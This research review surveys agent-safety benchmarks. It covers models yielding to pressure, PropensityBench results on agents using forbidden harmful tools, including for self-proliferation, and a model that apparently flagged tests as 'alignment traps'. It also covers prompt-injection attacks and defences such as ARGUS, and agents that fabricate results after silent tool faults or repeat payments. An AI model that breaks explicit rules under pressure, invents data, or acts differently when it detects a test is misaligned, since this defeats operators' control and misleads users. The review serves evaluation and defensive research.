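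Another problem is that the models initially got only 53% to 66% of the pathology questions right, when random guessing would get half. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, between about half and nine-tenths of the correct answers that the study kept were lucky guesses. A model loses much less by abandoning a guess than by abandoning something it knew.

Data from Yang and colleagues support this reading. On harder puzzles that a model could usually solve, it yielded in 3.0% of conversations after giving the right answer. On puzzles it usually could not solve, it yielded in 38.6% of conversations after happening to give the right answer and 34.7% after giving a wrong one. Answering correctly did little to keep a model from yielding unless it could find the answer reliably.

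Huang and Zhang directly changed the model's earlier answer by placing prepared text in its previous reply. When this text was a bare verdict that the models would not normally give, and they were asked again without pressure, they switched away from it about half as often as fresh, independent answers would predict. They switched even less often when the verdict came with a rationale. Under pressure, adding a rationale to the model's usual verdict reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only 3.1 points on average. Filler text that claimed careful thought but gave no argument provided much of the same protection. In arithmetic problems, a planted derivation could protect a wrong answer as well as a right one.

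## Agents under deadlines and planted instructions

An agent can be under pressure even when nobody is arguing with it, for example when a deadline is close and the permitted way to do the job has stopped working. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR in 2026, is a test built around that situation.

### One tool fails and the other is forbidden

Each scenario gives the agent a role, a task and two tools that could complete it. The instructions permit one tool, forbid the other, and describe the harm the forbidden one would cause. The permitted tool fails every time, with an error message that attributes the failure to the server, not the agent's request. The forbidden tool works on the first attempt. All the tools are simulated, so the test measures what an agent chooses to do, not whether it is skilled enough to do real damage.

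The first round contains only the task. Up to twelve more rounds follow, each opening with a message that applies more pressure than the last. The early messages come from automated systems and the last ones from executives or board members. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: tighter deadlines, financial losses, shrinking resources, threats to replace the agent, offers of more authority, or assurances that nobody is watching. The agent gets up to twelve turns per round, and the whole history stays in its context. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or no rounds remain.

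Running each of the 979 scenarios under each of the six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies or entrenches itself against its operators' wishes. Language models wrote the scenarios, and 54 reviewers with relevant degrees checked them.

The table shows how often six of the twelve tested models used the forbidden tool. The last column gives the share of rounds in which the agent declared it was giving up.

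| Model | First round only | Any round | Any round, harmless name | Rounds given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% | 28.2% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% | 5.2% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% | 20.4% |

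### How much of the rise comes from pressure?

Average misuse rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% with it, but the first figure covers only one round, while the second counts any use of the forbidden tool in thirteen rounds. The additional rounds alone would raise the rate. GPT-4o went from 4.7% to 46.1%, and a model with a constant 4.7% chance of misuse in every round would misuse the tool at least once in 46.5% of its runs (1 − 0.953^13).

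Repetition alone cannot explain every result. With a constant chance of breaking the rule in each round, Gemini 2.0 Flash would have gone from 3.7% to at most 39%, but it reached 78%. It became more likely to break the rule in later rounds, possibly because of the pressure or the growing record of failed calls in its context.

More than 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages contributed to the violations. But a polite request to continue might have had the same effect, and the benchmark has no control run with twelve neutral reminders to test this.

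### The effect of a harmless name

The comparison between tool names is more convincing, because it is a paired test in which only the name changes. In one scenario, a tool called "use_fake_data" becomes "use_synthetic_data", while its description and the warning against it stay the same. When harmless names replaced alarming ones, average misuse rose from 46.9% to 64.2%. o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, overtaking o3-mini's, which rose from 33.2% to 50.8%.

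Sehwag and colleagues conclude that many models react to alarming words instead of reasoning about consequences. But when asked directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models correctly answered no in more than 99% of scenarios on average.

The study has much less support for another conclusion, that general capability is largely unrelated to safety under pressure. This conclusion is based on a correlation of about 0.10 with the models' ratings on a public leaderboard. With only twelve models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6.

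### Results for newer models

All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and Scale AI's *PropensityBench* leaderboard, updated on 25 November 2025, lists the same twelve. Meta ran the benchmark on Muse Spark before releasing the model in April 2026. The University of Maryland's announcement, *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, reports that Muse Spark had a lower propensity for harmful actions than other leading models but gives no figures.

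A low score can also mean that a model recognised the test. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that Muse Spark frequently flagged test scenarios as "alignment traps". Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* treats it as a threat if a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in deployment.

*Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) puts agents in civic settings and compares legitimate advocacy with subtle pressure to leave things out and open pressure to claim a false consensus. It reports that subtle pressure raised GPT-5.4's manipulation score from 1.0 to 2.1 and lowered its score for dissent, where higher is better, from 5.0 to 3.2. Claude Haiku refused or redirected every openly manipulative request, but its manipulation score rose to 2.6 under subtle pressure. As with the renamed tools, the model did worse when the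 request looked less alarming.

### Ordinary conduct or a worst case?

The benchmark in *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) measures how often an agent breaks a rule when the permitted tool has permanently stopped working and the pressure keeps rising. The paper presents this as a simulation of real-world pressure, but in ordinary work the permitted tool usually works and outages usually end. To estimate violations in service, an operator would also need to know how often tasks meet the benchmark's conditions. If one task in a thousand did, a misuse rate of 46.9% would mean about one violation in 2,100 tasks.

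Testing this case is still reasonable, since engineers also assume a fault has occurred when they measure coverage. One violation in 2,100 tasks might be tolerable for small refunds but not for the dangerous capabilities in this benchmark. The test could also be harsher. Its messages are fixed in advance, and Sehwag and colleagues expect that pressure that adapts to the agent's replies could produce more misuse. Its rules are also unusually explicit, whereas a workplace may never have written down which shortcuts it forbids.

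Because the permitted route never works, the best an agent can do is stop and report the failure. On the main score, however, an agent that stops at once does no better than one that keeps calling the broken tool until its turns run out. Both score zero, the best possible score. The benchmark records giving up separately, but the run continues with the next pressure message. GPT-4o could therefore give up in 52% of rounds, more than any other model, and still use the forbidden tool in 46% of runs. By contrast, o3 gave up in only 12% of rounds and mostly avoided the forbidden tool by using up its turns.

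A more useful score would separate violations, accurate reports of failure, and runs that end with neither, so that an operator could tell these agents apart. The benchmark would also need some scenarios in which the permitted tool recovers after a few attempts. Otherwise, an agent that abandons every task at the first error would look ideal.

### Why do agents break the rules?

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, count a justified refusal as success when no permitted plan exists. In one scenario, a traveller must reach Tokyo by 9:00 and the rules forbid flying. The agent searches the train timetable, finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late, and checks the alternatives. It then writes that the policy leads to failure and that it will book a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, the agent refuses and explains that no permitted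 route is available.

Jiang and Tang interpret this as rationalisation, in which the agent recognises the rule, learns step by step that following it means failing, and then argues for setting it aside. Their main measure is the share of applicable rules an agent follows at each step, averaged over the run. They also tested three mitigations. One repeats the rules prominently, one has the agent criticise its own plan before acting, and one, *pressure isolation*, keeps urgent messages and tool problems away from the part of the system that plans.

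| Model | Mitigation | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.711 | 0.545 |
| GPT-4o | Repeated rules | 0.683 | 0.511 |
| GPT-4o | Self-criticism | 0.709 | 0.529 |
| GPT-4o | Pressure isolation | 0.707 | 0.561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 0.692 | 0.468 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pressure isolation | 0.683 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 0.458 | 0.328 |
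| Qwen3-32B | Repeated rules | 0.523 | 0.409 |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-criticism | 0.456 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-32B | Pressure isolation | 0.401 | 0.354 |

Self-criticism made almost no difference. Pressure isolation helped Gemini considerably and GPT-4o very little. For Qwen3-32B, repeating the rules worked better than isolation, which weakens the paper's conclusion that developers should prefer changing a system's architecture to changing its prompt. Isolation also requires a harness with a separate planner, and without information about deadlines, that planner cannot account for legitimate ones.

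The evidence that models trade safety for results under pressure is mixed. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 0.609 to 0.690 under high pressure, which Jiang and Tang interpret as a sign of this trade. But only two of the five models succeeded more often under pressure. The success rate also counts both goals reached by breaking rules and justified refusals, so it doesn't show which of the two increased.

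Jiang and Tang further argue that stronger reasoning makes the problem worse because capable models write better excuses. GPT-4o graded each model's reasoning, including its own, for rationalisation on a scale from 0 to 5. If excuses drove the violations, rule-following should have fallen more in models with higher grades. Yet it fell by only 0.034 in Llama-3-70B, which scored 3.5, and by 0.104 in Qwen3-8B, which scored 1.6. The excuses may accompany violations without causing them.

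### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in a document, tool result or other material, hoping an agent will treat it as an instruction. The user may have done nothing wrong and may never see the text.

Many tests of resistance to planted instructions use requests that already say exactly what to do, such as sending a stated sum to a stated account. An agent can pass these tests by ignoring every instruction in the material it reads. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentLure, a benchmark where that strategy fails. For example, an agent asked to pay the latest electricity bill has to take the amount and the account from the bill, and an agent asked to do what a colleague requested by email has to follow the instructions in that email.

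This also makes attacks harder to block. A planted request for a second payment uses the same payment tool as the real task, so a list of permitted tools cannot stop it. The defence has to determine whether a detail in the document is a legitimate part of the task.

AgentLure has ten tasks in each of four settings (banking, travel, office work and workplace chat). Each task appears with eight types of attack, giving 320 attacked samples. Depending on the type, the planted text arrives through tool descriptions, tool results, retrieved documents, stored memory, add-on skills or messages from other agents. One script checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attack succeeded. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the agent, a small and fairly old model, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

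### Attack success and task success

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so that figure means little without task success. The table compares an undefended agent with four defences. ToolFilter allows only the tools that seem necessary for the user's request. MELON runs the agent again with part of its input masked and compares the tool calls. DRIFT checks actions against a plan derived from the request. ARGUS, which Weng and colleagues propose, traces each detail of an action to its source. It allows the action only if trustworthy passages support it and it stays within the user's request.

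| Defence | Attack success | Task success, no attack | Task success, under attack | Neither (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | 32.8% |
| ToolFilter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 55.9% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% | 87.5% |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 56.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 62.1% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the smallest possible share of attacked runs in which neither the attacker nor the user got what they wanted. The true share is higher if some agents did what both wanted, for instance by paying the real bill and then making the attacker's payment too. Reporting whether the user, the attacker, both or neither succeeded in each run would remove this uncertainty.

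MELON let the fewest attacks succeed, but it completed the user's task in only about one in nine attacked runs. ARGUS offers a much better compromise between blocking attacks and completing tasks when task success is measured without an attack. Under attack, it prevented most of the harm but completed slightly fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Weng and colleagues score each defence by multiplying the share of attacks that fail by task success without an attack, which gives ARGUS 84.2% and ToolFilter 59.3%. If they used task success under attack instead, ARGUS would score about 33% and ToolFilter about 32%.

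AgentLure is harder than AgentDojo, an older benchmark, because a defense must block the attack without also blocking the document that the agent needs. The attacks themselves succeed less often. The undefended agent fell for 28.8% of attacks on AgentLure, compared with 38.1% on AgentDojo.

Tests with fixed attacks also overstate how well a defence works, because real attackers can study it and adapt. Weng and colleagues therefore gave the people who had written the attacks full details of ARGUS and had them rewrite each attack. Overall attack success rose only from 3.8% to 5.9%, but success for attacks through messages between agents rose from 2.5% to 15.0%, or from one sample in 40 to six in 40. They ran each rewritten attack once, whereas a real attacker can plant many documents and needs only one to work. The relevant measure is therefore closer to pass@k, the chance that at least one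 of k attempts succeeds, than to the success rate of a single attempt.

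## Tool failures with and without an error message

An agent can also read false information when nobody is attacking it. A timeout produces an error message, but an outdated timetable looks like any other result. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared the two kinds of fault on the same tasks and recorded separately whether agents noticed a fault and whether they recovered from it. The Princeton tests mostly used faults with explicit errors and measured only the loss of accuracy.

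### One trial, from fault to score

The 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated services (such as travel booking, share trading and car controls) run as Python programs. A typical task has five user messages. Six models attempted each task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults. Extra runs with an added instruction bring the total to 1,920 trials.

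Three of the faults produce an explicit error: the tool times out, is missing, or rejects a parameter as if someone had renamed it. The fourth returns a plausible but wrong value, which can be a number off by 20% to 60%, a list missing an item, or a changed field.

Suppose the agent's second tool call asks for a car's fuel level. In a task with five user messages, the fault can strike from the second call onwards. The tank holds 10 gallons, but the agent reads 14. The simulated car still has 10 gallons, and a second lookup would return the right figure. Kraishan scores such a trial on four measures:

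- **Noticing:** A second language model, the judge, reads the tool call, its result and what the agent said next. It decides whether the agent treated the result as a problem, without knowing whether there was a fault.
- **Replanning:** The agent's next action differs from the affected call, in either the tool or its arguments.
- **Recovery:** The simulated services end in exactly the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model.
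- **Repetition:** After the fault, the agent calls the same tool at least three times in a row.

Replanning is the hardest measure to interpret. An agent that believes the 14-gallon reading and starts the engine counts as having replanned, because starting the engine is a different action from checking the fuel, while an agent that sensibly retries after a timeout does not. Recovery is also defined more narrowly here than elsewhere in this report, because stopping safely counts only if the fault-free run ended in the same state.

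### Which faults do agents notice?

| Condition | Problem reported | Same end state as a fault-free run | Same tool three times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | not measured | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

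Agents noticed 91.3% of the faults that came with an explicit error and 58.8% of the silent ones. The fairest comparison is between timeouts and wrong values, since both typically occurred at the second call. The other two faults could occur only when the agent called a particular tool, and in more than a quarter of their trials it never did. Kraishan excluded trials in which the fault never occurred.

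Agents reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value, but this overstates how well they detect wrong values because they also reported one in 26.8% of fault-free trials. If they would have reported a problem in 26.8% of the wrong-value trials anyway, the wrong value led to a report in about 44% of the rest, or (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8). The same calculation gives 88% for explicit errors.

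All six models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also struggle with faults that produce no error message. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark in which many tasks can be completed another way if a tool breaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when no tool failed, 49% when a tool returned a temporary explicit error, and 6% when a tool once returned a corrupted result in the right format. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 71%, 60% and 7%.

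An agent that doesn't notice a tool fault can give a confident wrong answer. In one run that Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) describe in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. To test whether the content of the faulty result was responsible, they kept the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

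### Recovery when fault-free runs disagree

Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The models ran with a randomness setting of 1.0, and two end states counted as different if even one field differed. Almost a quarter of fault-free runs also hit the limit of 15 tool calls, so two runs could stop at different points. Agreement ranged from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 41.7% for three of the other models.

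This makes 63.3% the right baseline for recovery. If an agent reaches its usual end state in 80% of runs and ends somewhere different each time in the rest, two of its runs will agree 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), even if nothing breaks. The recovery rate after timeouts is less than four points below the 63.3% baseline, a difference that could be chance. A baseline of 100% would make timeouts seem to ruin 40% of trials.

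Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. In the simple example, the agent would reach its usual end state in about 50% of runs instead of 80%. Some of that drop may have been unavoidable, because Kraishan removed a tool that the benchmark's own solution uses, and some tasks may have had no other solution. Kraishan describes this as the one fault that no retry can undo. An agent that stopped and reported the missing tool would usually have counted as failing to recover.

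The other three faults may still do some harm. The 95% confidence interval for fault-free agreement runs from 53% to 73%, so the study could easily miss a loss of a few points. The end state also doesn't include what the agent tells the user. If the agent reads 14 gallons and assures the driver that there is enough fuel for the trip, the simulated car is unchanged, so the trial can still count as a full recovery.

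The timing of the faults probably made recovery easier too. Each run had only one fault, typically at the third call, and the reference solutions typically take seven calls. Real outages can last longer. When Kaynar and colleagues blocked access to a file or other resource for the whole run, agents found the right answer by another route in only 6.6% of runs, although they failed honestly in 78.1%.

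For the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. After Kraishan also accounted for differences between models, the ratio was 1.3, which could be due to chance. Across all faults combined, agents recovered from 55.6% of the faults they noticed and 55.7% of those they didn't. But agents often miss wrong values, which seldom change the end state, and this raises the recovery rate for unnoticed faults.

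The repetition figures are weak evidence that agents get stuck. Many tasks require several calls to the same tool, and Kraishan did not measure repetition in fault-free runs. Agents repeated exactly the same call three times in a row in fewer than 2% of trials with a fault.

Other benchmarks show large differences between repeated runs. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, ran two leading agents again on some of its tasks, and their results matched the first attempt in 78% of cases. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran each configuration of a scientific agent five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not others. They estimate that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each.

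### Do reasoning and reminders help?

Kraishan tested three pairs of models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3), each with one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and replanned 10.4 points more often. They recovered 2.4 points less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Most of the difference in noticing and replanning comes from Qwen3, whose reasoning version noticed faults 16.6 points less often and replanned 17.8 points more often.

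The lower rate of noticing may partly reflect how Kraishan measured it. An agent that notices a fault but does not mention it counts as having missed it. A reasoning model that identifies the problem privately and then tries something else therefore counts as replanning without noticing.

Other studies suggest that reasoning can reduce fabricated answers without making success more likely. When Kaynar and colleagues removed step-by-step reasoning from their four agents, fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, while correct answers stayed at about 46%. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) ran two DeepSeek models on ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. The models completed 27 of 160 tasks with extended reasoning and the same number without it.

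Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. They detected 60.6% of wrong values without this instruction and 59.6% with it. A longer prompt worked much better on ToolMaze. It included a warning that tools might fail and instructions to check that values were reasonable and to stop if no route remained. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate under temporary silent faults rose from 7% to 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6% to 28%. ToolMaze's corrupted results include impossible values, such as negative stock counts, which may be easier to spot than a fuel level that is 40% too high.

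Telling agents to be honest has a similar limit. In Kaynar and colleagues' test, an instruction never to invent data reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not after partial data, where the fabrication rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. An agent cannot report missing rows if it has not detected that they are missing.

A check outside the model can help with silent faults. Panthi and Abdelfattah's program learns patterns from fault-free runs, such as prices always being positive, and adds a warning when a result breaks one. The warning lists other tools the agent could use. The completion rate on ToolMaze tasks with silent faults rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models, but a warning without the list of tools made no measurable difference. The program also caught fewer than half of a separate set of faults modelled on real incidents, and completion did not improve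 on those.

### How reliable is the judge?

All the figures for noticing depend on the judge's labels. To check them, Kraishan labelled 100 trials by hand. The original scheme distinguished between agents that did not react, agents that acknowledged a problem, and agents that noticed something odd but explained it away. The human and the judge agreed poorly on these three labels, with a kappa of 0.47. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

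κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kraishan then reduced the labels to two, based on whether or not the agent treated the result as a problem. Agreement on the 92 trials that both raters had labelled was 85.9%, against about 55% expected by chance, so kappa rose to 0.69. The study therefore cannot reliably measure how often agents notice a strange value and explain it away. Kraishan chose the two labels after seeing the disagreements and tested them on the same trials, which may inflate the agreement.

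The judge and the human disagreed on 14% of trials. This is unlikely to explain the 32.5-point gap between explicit and silent faults unless the errors were concentrated in one group. If the sample was representative, only about 20 of the hand-labelled trials involved a wrong value, which is too few to rule this out. The 9.3-point gap between reasoning and other models is more doubtful, because a small difference in how the judge labels their replies could produce it.

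*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) finds that a judge's error rate can vary with the agent it is judging, so a judge validated on one version of an agent may give misleading results on the next. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that agreement between judges and humans also varies with the choice of judge and prompt, with kappas from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of the two.

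Judges agree more when they have a known answer to compare with. Two judges in Kaynar and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.58 when they sorted runs into types of behaviour, but 0.91 when they checked final answers against the correct ones. Judging whether a model noticed a tool failure requires more hand-labelled trials because there is no known answer to check against, especially for failures without an error message.

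### The same error, delivered differently

A model can act differently on the same explicit error depending on where the harness puts it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) delivered identically worded errors in different ways to 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models ran without randomness, so any difference in a model's next action came from the delivery.

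The first study used 60 invented scenarios, each with a temporary error, a correctable one and a permanent one. The correct response is to repeat the call after a temporary error, change it after a correctable one, and stop and tell the user after a permanent one. The harness either left the error in the tool's result or removed the failed call and described the error in a note in the user's message. The study tested each version with and without one sentence of guidance on what to do. The table shows how often two of the models responded correctly.

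| Delivery | Qwen3-8B, temporary | Llama-3.1-8B, temporary | Qwen3-8B, permanent | Llama-3.1-8B, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result | 0% | 98% | 100% | 2% |
| Tool result, with guidance | 8% | 98% | 100% | 10% |
| Note | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Note, with guidance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Llama looked far better than Qwen at handling temporary failures when errors were left in the tool result, but the two were equal when given a note. Llama's failure to stop after permanent errors also depended on how the error was delivered. In the second study, the harness kept the failed call in the history and put the note and guidance in a new user message, and Llama stopped 98% of the time. No single form of delivery was best for every model, though. With this one, Llama repeated the call after only 82% of temporary errors, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse than when the failed call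 was removed.

The guidance states the correct action, so a high score with guidance shows that a model follows advice, but not that it can diagnose the error. The advice to retry is safe only because these tools just read data. If a tool made payments, retrying could repeat one that had already gone through.

Woo and colleagues then built a system that detects errors and adds the new user message automatically. On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, it raised pass rates by 14.2 points for three smaller models and 10.5 points for two larger ones, although its rules supplied the right guidance for only 29.8% of the benchmark's errors. On Kraishan's tasks, it made no measurable difference. Timeouts and renamed parameters had done little harm to performance there even without the system, and the system gives no guidance about missing tools.

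In a small test, a data service refused access to a coding agent. With an added error message, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the message, it reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in 5.

Some differences between harnesses come from the inference engine (the program that runs a model and turns its text into tool calls) rather than from recovery. In runs without faults, Llama-3.3-70B passed 82% of ToolMaze tasks on Woo and colleagues' engine and 24% on llama.cpp, a widely used alternative. On Kraishan's tasks, three popular engines each ended at least 120 runs with an error because they could not parse Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls or rejected its conversation history.

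Differences in recovery scores between harnesses may come from the harnesses rather than the models, and even a shared harness can favour a model that copes well with its way of delivering errors. Evaluators should first check that scores are similar across harnesses when there are no faults, and count parsing failures separately. They can then test each model with several ways of delivering errors, or in the harness it will be deployed in. Woo and colleagues tested only open models with up to 70 billion parameters, so the leading models may be less sensitive to how errors are delivered.

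## Recovering from a lost confirmation without repeating the action

An agent can safely repeat a lookup after a timeout, but repeating a payment may charge the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents recover when a fault occurs during a task that changes an outside system, such as renewing a subscription or altering a database. Each trial pairs two runs that start from the same state. A log records every change that takes effect, even if the agent receives no confirmation of it.

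### One renewal, two charges

Suppose an agent has to renew a customer's subscription:

1. The agent sends the renewal to the payment service.
2. The service charges the card.
3. The connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees a timeout.
4. The agent's harness sends the renewal again.
5. The service treats this as a new request and charges the card a second time. This time the confirmation arrives.
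6. The agent reports that it has renewed the subscription.

The timeout would have looked the same if the first request had never reached the service. In that case, sending it again would have been right, and giving up would have left the customer without a subscription. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, guidance for software engineers, explains that it is fairly simple to perform an action at most once (send one request) or at least once (keep sending until a confirmation arrives), but harder to perform it exactly once.

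The subscription is active, so the agent's final report is true, and a grader that reads only the report or checks only the subscription's status would pass the run. In an invoice task with frequent faults, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, found that 96% of runs met every requirement for the final state, but 76% had repeated an action. The agent had instructions to retry without checking, so 76% is not a normal rate. Comparing the whole database with the correct one, as *τ-bench* does, would catch a second charge that is still there, but not one that the agent had already refunded or an email sent twice.

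### When the fault strikes and what can be undone

Sah and colleagues classify faults by their timing. If a fault occurs *before the change*, the payment service has done nothing and a retry is safe. A fault *during the change* leaves the change half finished, for example with the card charged but the subscription not extended. A fault *after the change* means the charge is complete and only the confirmation is missing.

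They also classify actions by whether anyone can undo them. Creating a release tag in Git, a system that tracks versions of code, is *reversible* because deleting the tag restores the earlier state. A payment is *compensatable* because a refund offsets it, though both entries stay on the customer's statement. Paging an engineer at night is *irreversible*.

### Recovery and damage as separate measures

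*Conditional recovery success* is the share of trials solved at baseline that the agent also completes with the fault. A trial counts as a success only if every required change happens exactly once. The *duplicate-effect rate* is the share of all trials in which some change takes effect more than once, and the *missing-effect rate* is the share that end without a required change. An evaluator needs both rates because an agent can avoid duplicates by never retrying, or avoid missing effects by always retrying.

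The main study tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, on twelve workflows that Sah and colleagues had kept out of development. The fault was always the same: the change was made, but its confirmation was lost. Two harnesses, three recovery methods and 20 repetitions gave 2,880 paired trials, each with a baseline run and a run with the fault. The agents succeeded in 2,406 baseline runs (83.5%), and in 1,124 of those trials (46.7%) they also recovered from the fault. None of the 474 trials that failed in the baseline succeeded with the fault, so ordinary variation between runs probably explains little of the drop.

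The 46.7% is an average over the three recovery methods, so it depends on which methods Sah and colleagues chose to include:

| Method | Conditional recovery | Trials with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Idempotency keys | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Local journal | 43.9% | 51.7% |

With *naive retry*, the harness repeats a call up to three times after any error. The local journal of the agent's own actions did little better, because it records that the agent sent a charge but not whether the charge went through.

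### What idempotency keys can and cannot do

An action is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. To make a request idempotent, the sender attaches the same label, called an *idempotency key*, to the original request and every retry. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for every repeat, even if that result was an error. In the renewal example, the second request would return the confirmation of the first charge, and the customer would pay only once.

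This works only if the service honours keys, and most services in the benchmark do not. The table shows conditional recovery for eleven of the twelve workflows. The agents never completed the twelfth, a file swap, even in the baseline.

| Workflow | Naive retry | With keys | Protection against a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription renewal | 40.0% | 100% | Service honours keys |
| International transfer | 65.0% | 100% | Service honours keys |
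| Notices to other software | 100% | 100% | Service honours keys |
| Database restructuring | 52.1% | 72.9% | Database rejects an identical change |
| Release tag in Git | 100% | 100% | Git rejects an identical tag |
| Switch to a new software version | 100% | 100% | Repeating it changes nothing |
| Five others | 0% | 0% | None |

Keys prevented duplicates in 76 trials, all in the two payment workflows. Sah and colleagues warn against crediting keys with the gain in database restructuring, where the database itself blocks a repeat. Recovery depended less on whether an action was reversible than on whether repeating it was harmless. In the two irreversible workflows, the agents always recovered when sending notices to other software but never when paging an engineer.

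The overall gain from keys, 10.7 percentage points, is not statistically established, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0 to 24.2 points. Sah and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing workflows at random from the twelve, allowing repeats. About 3% of such draws contain none of the three workflows that improved, which is enough to put the lower end at exactly zero. More runs of the same twelve workflows would not solve this. The uncertainty is mainly about how many services honour keys, since the benefit was large and clear for both payment workflows.

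In a further experiment that supports this reading, Sah and colleagues made all twelve workflows honour keys and ran two newer models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Conditional recovery was 97.2%, compared with 33.2% for the same models when only some services honoured keys. None of the 960 trials had a duplicate. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened before the agent had called any tool.

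The key also has to stay the same between attempts. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model rewrites its request on each retry, so a key calculated from the request's wording may not match the earlier one. *UndoBench* calculates its keys from the task, the tool and the tool's arguments. With these keys, if a customer wants two identical gift subscriptions in one task, the service would treat the second purchase as a repeat and drop it, causing a missing effect.

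*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well agents manage keys themselves, using nine recent models, six simulated services and a log of completed changes to find duplicates. When every action that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key, four of the models used one in 98% of runs with a fault, and their duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In tests with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those led to a duplicate. In two cases an agent made up a new key for the retry, and both led to a duplicate.

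### Who sends the second request?

In *UndoBench*, the harness seems to send most of the repeated tool calls without calling the model again. Faults raised the average number of tool calls per run from 1.54 to 2.40, but the average number of model calls only from 2.04 to 2.32. The results therefore reflect the harness's retry policies more than the models' judgement.

This may be why newer models did no better. Without a fault, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 80.7% of runs and GLM-5.2 completed 77.7%. With naive retry, their conditional recovery was 21.1% and 21.9%, about half that of the small Llama models. They also produced duplicates in 65.6% and 51.3% of trials. When services honoured keys, recovery rose to about 33% for both models, but that gain also fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.053).

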